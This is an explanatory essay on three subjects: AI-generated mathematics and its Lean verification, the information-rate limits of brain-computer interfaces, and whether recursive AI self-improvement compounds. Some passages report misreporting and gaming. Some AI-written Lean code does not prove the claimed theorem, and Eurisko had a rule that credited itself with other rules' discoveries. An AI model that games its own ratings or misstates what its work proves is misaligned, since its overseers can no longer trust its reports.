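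In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston was less concerned with whether unread proofs are correct than with whether people understand the mathematics. He thought the controversy over the four colour theorem showed that people wanted to understand the proof, since few of them doubted the result. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes his measure of success, "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

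In the 1970s Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, faster than other mathematicians could understand the ideas behind them. Mathematicians began advising one another to stay out of the field because he would leave little to prove. He concluded that he had published answers without explaining the thinking that led to them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into teaching others how he thought, and many people joined him.

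### AI systems on open problems

AI systems in 2026 have produced new results on a scale Thurston could not have matched. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recounts how, in May, an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The ten advances followed in August, with formal proofs. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

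Machines have also overtaken people at formalising. Buzzard was leading a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem when, in September, Anthropic announced that one of its models had done so. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard congratulates the company and notes that its model followed a 1995 account of the proof, while he had been working on a more modern one.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, the company said about 10,000 AI agents had found it in some 88 hours. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later compared the paper with its Lean code and found that they contain different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves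 the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The paper would therefore have misled anyone who read it to learn why the checked proof works.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* gives the company's estimate that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, so the published results are a selection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

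Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three in less than 24 hours. They contained a sign error, and none had come with Lean code. Fourteen others were revised. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some serious errors among the more than half of the proofs that Lean has not checked.

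Lean code has not settled the rest either. In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett describes running all the formal proofs and finding them internally consistent, though he says he understood none of them. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, warned that AI-written code needs further tests, which nobody had yet done systematically for this release. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post as saying that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

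Experts who read the papers disagree about their quality. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era. One paper proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that the paper had simplified his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

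Kim's remark shows how people can use a result they don't understand as a step in their own arguments. They can't reuse its method in the same way.

### Seventeen million lines

The most extreme case came on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, and it determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, after four checks:

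1. The library's own statement of the hypothesis is correct. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described this statement long before anyone had a proof, and experts had examined it.
2. Alpöge's code runs without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own computers.
3. The code proves that statement and not something easier. Two independent tools compared them.
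4. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accept the proof. Lean had had a bug in its kernel earlier in the year, so agreement between them matters.

Sutherland also checked the proof, including the extension of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions, and found that its main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

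Alpöge's part was to adapt a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, who had settled a similar question in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's part and that his description of it "might make zero sense".

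### What mathematicians say about their work

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao, who in October had not expected a solution before 2050, said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof and compared it to strip-mining. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying". Ana Caraiani, of Imperial College London, called it largely a victory for human mathematics, because the proof rests on structures that people built.

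Some deny that the 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians must be able to share a proof and gain understanding from it. This definition would fit most published mathematics, but it includes too much in the meaning of "proof". Number theorists have written many papers that assume the Riemann hypothesis. If the formal proof is correct, they can drop the assumption wherever the proof covers it, whether or not anyone calls it a proof. Thurston's complaint that people gain few new ways of thinking from such a result is stronger, and it doesn't depend on a definition.

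In a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer, Tao argued that the profession should give less prestige to whoever first proves a theorem and more to those who explain it, check it and find its "right proof rather than its first proof". Others object to how the companies behave. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists said that treating open problems as benchmarks harms mathematics, and after the October release the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

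In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and other formalisers welcome AI's help but fear that formalising everything as fast as possible would do lasting damage. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes how a start-up's AI agents have already turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. That is around 2,100 lines per page, so few people will learn geometry by reading the Lean version.

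Mathematicians can also use these tools on work they understand. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor explains how he formalises his own papers with the help of AI systems and uses the results to improve his research. Like Scholze, he starts from an argument he already knows, but the AI does work that Commelin's group did by hand. It is hard to tell whether Taylor learns as much from the process as Scholze did.

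In an interview recorded before Alpöge's announcement, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave two reasons why people might not understand a machine's proof. It may be badly explained, in which case mathematicians can work through it, perhaps with AI's help, or it may be too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. Nobody yet knows which is true of the Riemann proof, but Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explaining some of its methods.

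## Brain-computer interfaces and the speed limit between brain and machine

A mathematician who wants to learn from a machine's proof has to read it at human speed and type or speak her questions. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks this slow exchange holds people back. He proposes using a brain-computer interface, a device that picks up brain signals and turns them into text or commands. Some of these devices also send signals into the brain.

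In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), Musk argued that people already have an extra layer of thinking in their phones and laptops, but communicate less than one bit per second averaged over a day. To an AI that exchanged terabits per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He hoped implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. Social Capital, an investment firm, makes the same case by comparing the brain to a fibre-optic connection that can reply only through a 1990s modem.

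If Musk is right, implants could give people part of the advantage that Yudkowsky expects a self-improving machine to have, a fast link between the part that thinks and its tools. But Musk's forecasts have been optimistic. In 2017, MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* reported his view that healthy people could get implants within eight to ten years.

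### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, or 3 bits, and picking one of a thousand takes about 10. If some options are likelier than others, the average information per choice is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only 0.47 bits per toss, because people can usually guess the result.

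Psychologists began measuring human information rates in bits per second in the 1950s. William Hick had volunteers press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains, their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling of the choices added the same amount of time. At the rate of about 5 bits per second that such experiments found, that is a fifth of a second. Paul Fitts applied the idea to movement by having people move their forearms quickly between targets, and they reached 10 to 12 bits per second.

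Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate the information rate of an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 characters per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.8 bits and the typist would produce 48 bits per second. But English is predictable, and someone who has read the preceding text needs only about one more bit to know the next character, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, which shows that they rely on this predictability too. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes the keys, because that doesn't affect the manuscript.

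The figure of one bit per character is slightly low for human readers. *Information Theory and Language* describes a study in which 683 people guessed the next character of English texts. Their guesses gave an estimate of 1.4 bits per character, or 1.2 when the researchers used only the best guessers. Estimates from language models are just above 1 bit. With the human figures, the same typist produces 12 to 14 bits per second.

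At 5 bits per word, averaging one bit per second around the clock would take 17,280 words a day, which someone typing 120 words a minute could produce in less than two and a half hours. Most people probably say and write fewer words than that, so Musk may be right about the daily average, but it is low mainly because people spend most of the day not communicating.

### Why speech has two speeds

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits per second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the languages range from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, and speakers of the denser ones talk more slowly. Conveying 39 bits per second takes about eight syllables a second at 5 bits per syllable and about five at 8 bits.

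Zheng and Meister estimate that speech conveys only 13 bits per second. They assume a comfortable narration speed of 160 words a minute and count one bit per character, as they do for typing. Coupé's team got a higher figure mostly because they left out much of the context that makes language predictable, and they acknowledged that the true rate is lower. A listener who hears "she poured some milk into her cup of" can easily guess the next word, but a count based mainly on how often syllables occur still assigns that word several bits.

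Both figures are defensible, because the information in a sentence depends on what its receiver already expects. Musk similarly said in the interview that an internet meme conveys a lot in a few symbols to someone who knows the template.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister at the California Institute of Technology collected information rates for many activities and concluded that human behaviour overall runs at about 10 bits per second.

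| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |

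The senses take in far more information than a person uses at any moment. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion bits per second in total. The brain therefore seems to use about one bit in every hundred million for whatever the person is doing. Zheng and Meister have no explanation for this gap, and they point out that a single neuron can transmit 10 bits per second.

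Solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded is their best evidence that the muscles don't set the speed limit. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, then solved it blindfolded in about 7.3 seconds. Studying the cube required very little movement, so if the hands were the main limit, it should have taken much less time than solving it.

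But "about 10" loosely summarizes rates that differ tenfold, and the highest rates in the table are for taking information in. The rate for drawings is also too high, because it counts only the half second people saw them and not the time they took to name them. Zheng and Meister can ignore such differences because they want to explain a factor of a hundred million. The differences matter more to the argument about implants, because someone who could write as fast as she reads would be three or four times as fast as an advanced typist.

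Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, however many electrodes connected them, so a telephone would work as well. They call the belief that the connection would be faster "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, which makes her feel as if she could do all of them at once.

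### What implants do for paralysed people

Most successful implants record from areas of the brain that control movement. When a paralysed person tries to speak, neurons there still send commands for the lips, tongue and larynx. Software matches the pattern of activity to phonemes, the separate sounds of a language, and a language model turns these into likely words.

Pat Bennett, who has the motor neuron disease ALS, had four small sensors implanted in her brain in 2022. UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute* describes how she repeated sentences for about 25 four-hour sessions to train the software. The software then decoded her attempted speech at 62 words a minute, getting 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Another team reported 78 words a minute in 2023.

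Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old climate campaigner with ALS, has used a brain implant at home for nearly two years. According to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*, a June 2026 study found that the system, which has a vocabulary of 125,000 words, got 99.2% of words right when he copied sentences. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 when he typed by moving his head. He also used the implant to control a cursor, browse the web and do his job. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that his total was more than 1.9 million words.

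Another implant decodes attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout and needed as few as 30 sentences of calibration. *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that a man with a spinal cord injury typed 110 characters a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, and a participant with ALS typed 47. An earlier implant that decoded attempted handwriting reached 90 characters a minute.

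The table compares these speeds with those of healthy people, using Zheng and Meister's figures of five characters per word and one bit per character. It does not subtract errors, so it overstates the speed of systems that make many, such as Bennett's.

| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Head-controlled typing | 6 | 0.5 |
| Handwriting implant | 18 | 1.5 |
| Typing implant, faster user | 22 | 1.8 |
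| Speech implant, Harrell | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, Bennett | 62 | 5.2 |
| Fastest speech implant | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

The best implants are thus about half as fast as conversation. For Harrell, the ninefold gain over head-controlled typing was enormous, but how much he communicates depends on more than speed. At 56 words a minute, 1.9 million words take about 565 hours, and he used the implant for more than 3,800. He probably spent most of that time listening, thinking, resting or moving the cursor.

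In tests of cursor control, the user clicks whichever square lights up on a screen, and with 1,024 squares each correct click is worth 10 bits. Musk said on a podcast that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had doubled the world record with only 10 to 15% of the electrodes working. The transcript gives his rate as "a bit per second", which is probably a mishearing of "eight". Even 8 bits per second is hard to compare with speech, because the computer chooses the square and the user expresses nothing by clicking it.

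Researchers have also tried to avoid surgery. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* describes a 2026 system that measured magnetic fields outside the heads of nine healthy volunteers while they typed. It got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% for the best participant, and did not yet work in real time. When the signal was weak, its language model sometimes produced a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. The system mainly read the commands for finger movements, so it could not have produced text faster than the volunteers typed.

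Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, advertises a capacity of more than 200 bits per second for its implant in pre-clinical tests. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes how much information an interface can record, how much of it software can interpret, and how much of the interpreted information the user means to express. An increase in one need not bring an equal increase in the next.

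### Deciding what to say

Suppose a woman takes an hour to write a 1,000-word report. At 60 words a minute, she spends 17 minutes typing and the other 43 deciding what to write. An implant that took down her words instantly would save the 17 minutes and make her 1.4 times as fast. Improving the implant further would save no more time. If she already had the whole report in her head, she would need only the 17 minutes to type it, and the implant would save nearly all of that time.

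Licklider thought that most of his working time went to preparation. A faster channel between brain and machine might have shortened some of it, such as collecting data, but he would still have had to decide which experiments to compare.

The speech of people with paralysis shows that the channel out of the brain can limit communication. Harrell knew what he wanted to say but could not get it out. Healthy people speak faster than they type, so their fingers must slow them down to some extent. To increase speed, the team behind the typing implant suggests a stenographer's keyboard, on which users would press several keys at once, as Engelbart's users did.

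The evidence favours a mental limit on communicating faster than speech. If the tongue were the limit, we might expect speakers of every language to produce the same number of syllables per second, but Coupé found that they instead convey a similar number of bits per second. One weakness of this argument is that syllables carrying more information tend to contain more sounds and so take longer to pronounce. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (Futrell and Hahn, 2025) offers indirect support for a mental limit. In its simulations, codes that limited how much earlier information is needed to predict what comes next broke messages into pieces like words and phrases, and real languages also keep this amount low. This suggests that language has adapted to a limit on processing things in sequence, but it doesn't give the limit in bits per second.

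Musk plays podcasts at one and a half times or twice normal speed, and many people read faster than anyone talks. People can evidently take in language faster than a speaker delivers it, which weakens Zheng and Meister's claim that the telephone matches the speed of human thought. But the possible gain is perhaps a factor of two to four, far less than the factor of 100,000 between 10 bits per second and Musk's megabit per second.

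Sending information into the brain raises different problems. Zheng and Meister note that surgeons have put electrodes into the eyes of blind people for decades and that all these patients remain legally blind. They would rather have a computer describe the scene in words. Jiang is more hopeful about feedback, because electrical stimulation that produced a sense of touch has helped people control a robotic arm. He doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because the pattern in one pianist's brain suits her own hands and another person would still have to learn how his fingers respond. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts into memory, which would matter more to a mathematician than a physical skill would.

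### Replies to Zheng and Meister

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, according to a New York Times passage that the blog New Savanna (2024) reposted. But he said that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including these would give a vastly higher rate. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

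Sauerbrei's objection corrects the claim about behaviour as a whole but does little for Musk's case, because he wants to speed up deliberate communication, and people don't need to tell a computer how they keep their balance. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article on Paradromics' website, Angle puts the limit on perception and behaviour at less than 50 bits per second across a range of mental tasks. That limit is higher than Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second and covers the fastest rates they collected, but Musk's megabit per second is still at least 20,000 times faster.

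A deeper difficulty is that bits measure how surprising an outcome is, not how much thought produced it. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing one of 32 legal moves has produced 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, which is clearly not the speed of her thinking. *Information Theory and Cognition* recalls that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and the psychologist Lee Cronbach both warned against applying it too freely to the mind. Zheng and Meister's figure is therefore better evidence about how fast people can make and report simple choices than about all their mental activity.

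Jiang accepts most of their case but points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist, and its speed "remains an empirical question". Even if it does, he expects the gains from better implants to shrink. Software could save time at first by guessing a word before the user had finished trying to say it. But a word that becomes active in the brain may be only one of several she is considering, or one she has decided not to say. She still has to choose or confirm it, and there is a limit to how fast she can do that.

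### An experiment that could decide

No implant can yet settle the matter, because none is as fast as ordinary speech. They also read attempted movements, so they may inherit whatever limits the planning of speech. Once an implant can outpace the tongue, researchers could run a test like this:

1. Show volunteers a rapid series of problems with a known set of possible answers, such as matching pictures to words from a list. The answers should follow no pattern, so that a language model can't guess them.
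2. Have the volunteers answer through an implant that reads the intended choice, and count only answers that they confirm.
3. Run the implant at several speeds, from slower than speech to much faster, and plot correct bits per second against the speed of the channel.
4. Repeat the test with answers that the volunteers have learned in advance, so they have nothing left to decide.

If people are slow mainly because of their mouths and hands, the first curve should keep rising well past the speed of speech. If they are slow at deciding, the curve should level off however fast the implant becomes, though answers learned in advance might still come faster.

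Volunteers would need long practice first, since a curve that levels off early might only mean that they had not learned to use the device. Users of the typing implant improved steadily from session to session. Healthy people are also unlikely to accept brain surgery for an experiment, so the study would probably have to compare paralysed people who have implants to healthy people who speak.

News India Times' *She lost her voice* reports on the first participant in a Paradromics trial, a 68-year-old woman in Michigan whose speech has become very hard to understand. More than 400 electrodes record from the part of her brain that controls speech and send the signals out wirelessly. The company says researchers can tell from the recordings whether she is trying to speak, imagining speaking or listening. If they can decode imagined speech reliably, they could measure whether it is faster than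 talking.

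## Why the gains did not compound explosively

Many of the tools described so far have helped people make further gains. Halley used written records to work out a comet's period, Iverson built a programming language on algebraic notation, and engineers use computers to design computers. Yet human ability never grew explosively. Writers on the intelligence explosion disagree about whether this is because the brain stayed the same, because discoveries get harder, or because the gains did compound, but slowly. To judge between these explanations, it helps to know how strong this feedback must be before anyone would notice it.

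### What a loop adds to a first gain

If the feedback factor k is below 1, a first gain g grows towards a total of g/(1 − k), as in the compiler example. How long that takes also depends on k. After n rounds the total is

T = g + gk + gk² + … + gkⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying the sum by k moves every term one place along, so subtracting kT from T leaves only g − gkⁿ. Dividing by 1 − k gives

T = g(1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k)

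The term kⁿ shrinks towards zero, quickly if k is small and slowly if k is close to 1.

| k | Total from a first gain of 10% | Rounds needed to reach 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 1,000% | 230 |

If k is 0.2, the loop adds so little that a historian would credit the whole gain to the tool. If k is 0.9, the loop produces nine-tenths of the gain, but slowly. If each round takes a generation of 25 years, 22 rounds take 550 years, and people living through them would see only gradual progress. Small differences in k matter much more near 1, where going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total gain by ten. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured k for writing or numerals.

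### The part of the work that stays slow

In 1967 the American computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit that applies to any tool that speeds up only part of a job. If the tool makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Licklider's record of his working hours, in which preparation took about 85% of his "thinking" time, makes p 0.85.

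| Speed-up of the preparation | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 8 times | 3.9 times |
| 16 times | 4.9 times |
| Instant | 6.7 times |

Under Amdahl's law, the limit on the speedup is 1 divided by 0.15, or about 6.7. This figure is an illustration too, since Licklider observed only himself. The law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster computers take on bigger problems. Licklider might have done the same, because he had been avoiding problems that involved too much clerical work.

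The table also shows why a loop may weaken as it runs. Each doubling of the speed of preparation helps less than the one before, because the untouched 15% takes up a growing share of the remaining time. A loop that depends on such a tool can start with a high k and end with a low one, even if the tool keeps improving at the same rate.

### Every child starts afresh

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people improved their tools but not the brain that uses them. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, he adds that a brain can't hold all of science and that nobody can copy knowledge into a newborn.

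Each generation has to use part of what it gains from earlier knowledge to learn that knowledge. The best evidence for this comes from the economist Benjamin Jones. He found that over the twentieth century, the average age at which Nobel prizewinners and great inventors did their best-known work rose by about six years, and the age at which they began to produce major ideas rose by about eight. Using patent data, he also found that inventors had become more specialised and worked in larger teams. Jones called the cause of these changes the burden of knowledge.

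Chollet uses the same fact to argue the opposite. He lists longer training and narrower fields among the reasons science slows itself down, and expects something similar of any self-improving system. Jones's data can't settle the disagreement, because he studied only people and the disagreement is about machines, which could copy what an earlier version had learned and skip the training.

Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about Go over many centuries. This is good evidence that accumulated human skill need not limit a machine. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games and learn from each immediately, while a machine that studies diseases has to wait for experiments. AlphaGo Zero also did not improve its own method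 of learning, and Yudkowsky cites it as a case of fast progress without self-improvement.

Chollet also argued that if brains were the main limit, people with exceptionally high IQs would have extraordinary power over the world. Yudkowsky answered that even Einstein had much the same brain as everyone else, so comparing people reveals little about a mind with a different design. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide. That gap shows that better brains can matter a great deal, though humans also have a cumulative culture that chimpanzees mostly lack.

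### A program that could change its own rules

The unchanging brain does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, a system able to rewrite itself should do much better than people with tools. Lenat's Eurisko, the war-game champion from the 1980s, could rewrite itself, yet its progress stalled. It revised its own advice, for example by moving from investigating extreme cases to investigating cases close to the extremes.

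Lenat said that most of the thinking behind Eurisko went into writing its rules in a form that the rules themselves could change without breaking. Some of the changes were useless. For example, one rule raised its own rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

Lenat concluded that programs like Eurisko needed far more knowledge about the world, and he spent the next decades on Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts written out for computers. Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake, because an intelligent program should be able to produce such knowledge itself. On either view, Eurisko needed more than access to its own rules. But it started far below human ability, so its failure doesn't show what a more capable program would do with the same access.

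### Bottlenecks and harder discoveries

Chollet argues that bottlenecks and diminishing returns slow any self-improving system, not only those that rely on human brains. He points out that physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, though there were far more of them. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames the way people organise it, and he wouldn't expect that problem to hold back a single machine.

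In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace as in the early 1970s took more than 18 times as many researchers. Chips are an unusually good test of whether better tools speed up their own improvement, because engineers design them with computers, which makes the loop about as direct as any that people have built. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite this work as evidence that the loop is well below the self-sustaining level in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

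Yudkowsky replies that people often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. Chollet says that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, but Yudkowsky points out that this did not stop human brains from overtaking those of chimpanzees. Both are fair objections to the claim that bottlenecks stop progress, but they are less effective against the weaker claim that getting around each bottleneck takes extra effort, which is what Bloom's figures suggest.

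### Slow compounding

Chollet went further and wrote that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". Yudkowsky answered that a graph of world output on almost any timescale shows otherwise. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, including that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence. But he thought science had been speeding up because people use its results to get more results. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and engineers use quantum physics to build computers.

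Exponential growth shows that the gains compounded, but not that the loop would have kept going on its own, because the world's population and its number of researchers were growing too. Chip makers needed an 18-fold rise in researchers to keep up a steady rate of doubling.

In a 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every thousand years after they took up farming, and about every fifteen years since industrialization. Writing and written numerals appeared well into the farming period, but neither starts a new period in his account. Estimates of ancient output are mostly guesswork, and industry may have depended on centuries of written knowledge. Still, if writing had created a strong, fast feedback loop, its effect should be easier to find.

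A strong feedback loop can still produce slow growth if each gain takes a long time to feed back. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formula for how fast gains in AI research can grow. If the loop's strength, k, is above 1 and a gain takes τ years to come back as better research, the gain can't grow faster than (ln k)/τ per year, however much work people do in the meantime. With a k of 1.2 and a delay of 25 years, the limit is about 0.7% a year, so a gain needs at least 95 years to double. With a delay of six months, it could double in under two years.

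Burtsev also shows that a group can have a self-sustaining loop when none of its members does. Suppose each of two laboratories gets back 0.6 of every gain through its own work and another 0.5 through the other's inventions. Each laboratory would level off alone, with a k of 0.6, but the two together have a k of 1.1, which is enough to sustain the loop. This may help explain how Engelbart's laboratory could stall while the computer industry kept improving its own tools.

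### Do AI systems speed up AI research?

Rounds of improvement are shorter in AI research than they were in human history, and companies can copy a trained model exactly. Both differences remove limits that applied to people. Bottlenecks could still apply, and the companies' own figures provide little evidence about them, because most measure how much staff use AI.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart in a later OpenAI report described by Willison (2026). In September Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026), a figure based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

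Anthropic also said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He tried several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

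Cunningham and his colleagues, nine economists, tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They split it into three links:

1. More research effort improves algorithms. Recently both have roughly tripled each year, so they put this link at 1.
2. Better algorithms make models more capable. Tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In the form their equation needs, this link is about 6.5.
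3. More capable models add to research effort. This is the hardest link to measure.

The loop sustains itself if the three numbers multiply to more than 1. The third must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers, surveyed about a slightly different model, said AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point.

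On these figures the product, which serves as k, is about 0.56, so the loop would multiply an initial gain by about 2.3 and then level off. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. But the figure is an average over a period when the third link was probably getting stronger, so the latest value could be higher. Naam's figures, published in the same month, implied a k of only 0.1 to 0.2. The gap shows how little anyone knows about the third link.

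The loop could also strengthen and then fade, because some algorithms have little room to improve. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher, human or machine, can more than double that share. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and so far picks mainly the low-hanging fruit.

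METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR roughly estimates that each further 1% gain in speed took them about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, added little when they worked on an already optimised version. METR published this test in July, and newer models may do better.

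### The outside assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying unpublished benchmark scores, computing and staffing data, and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

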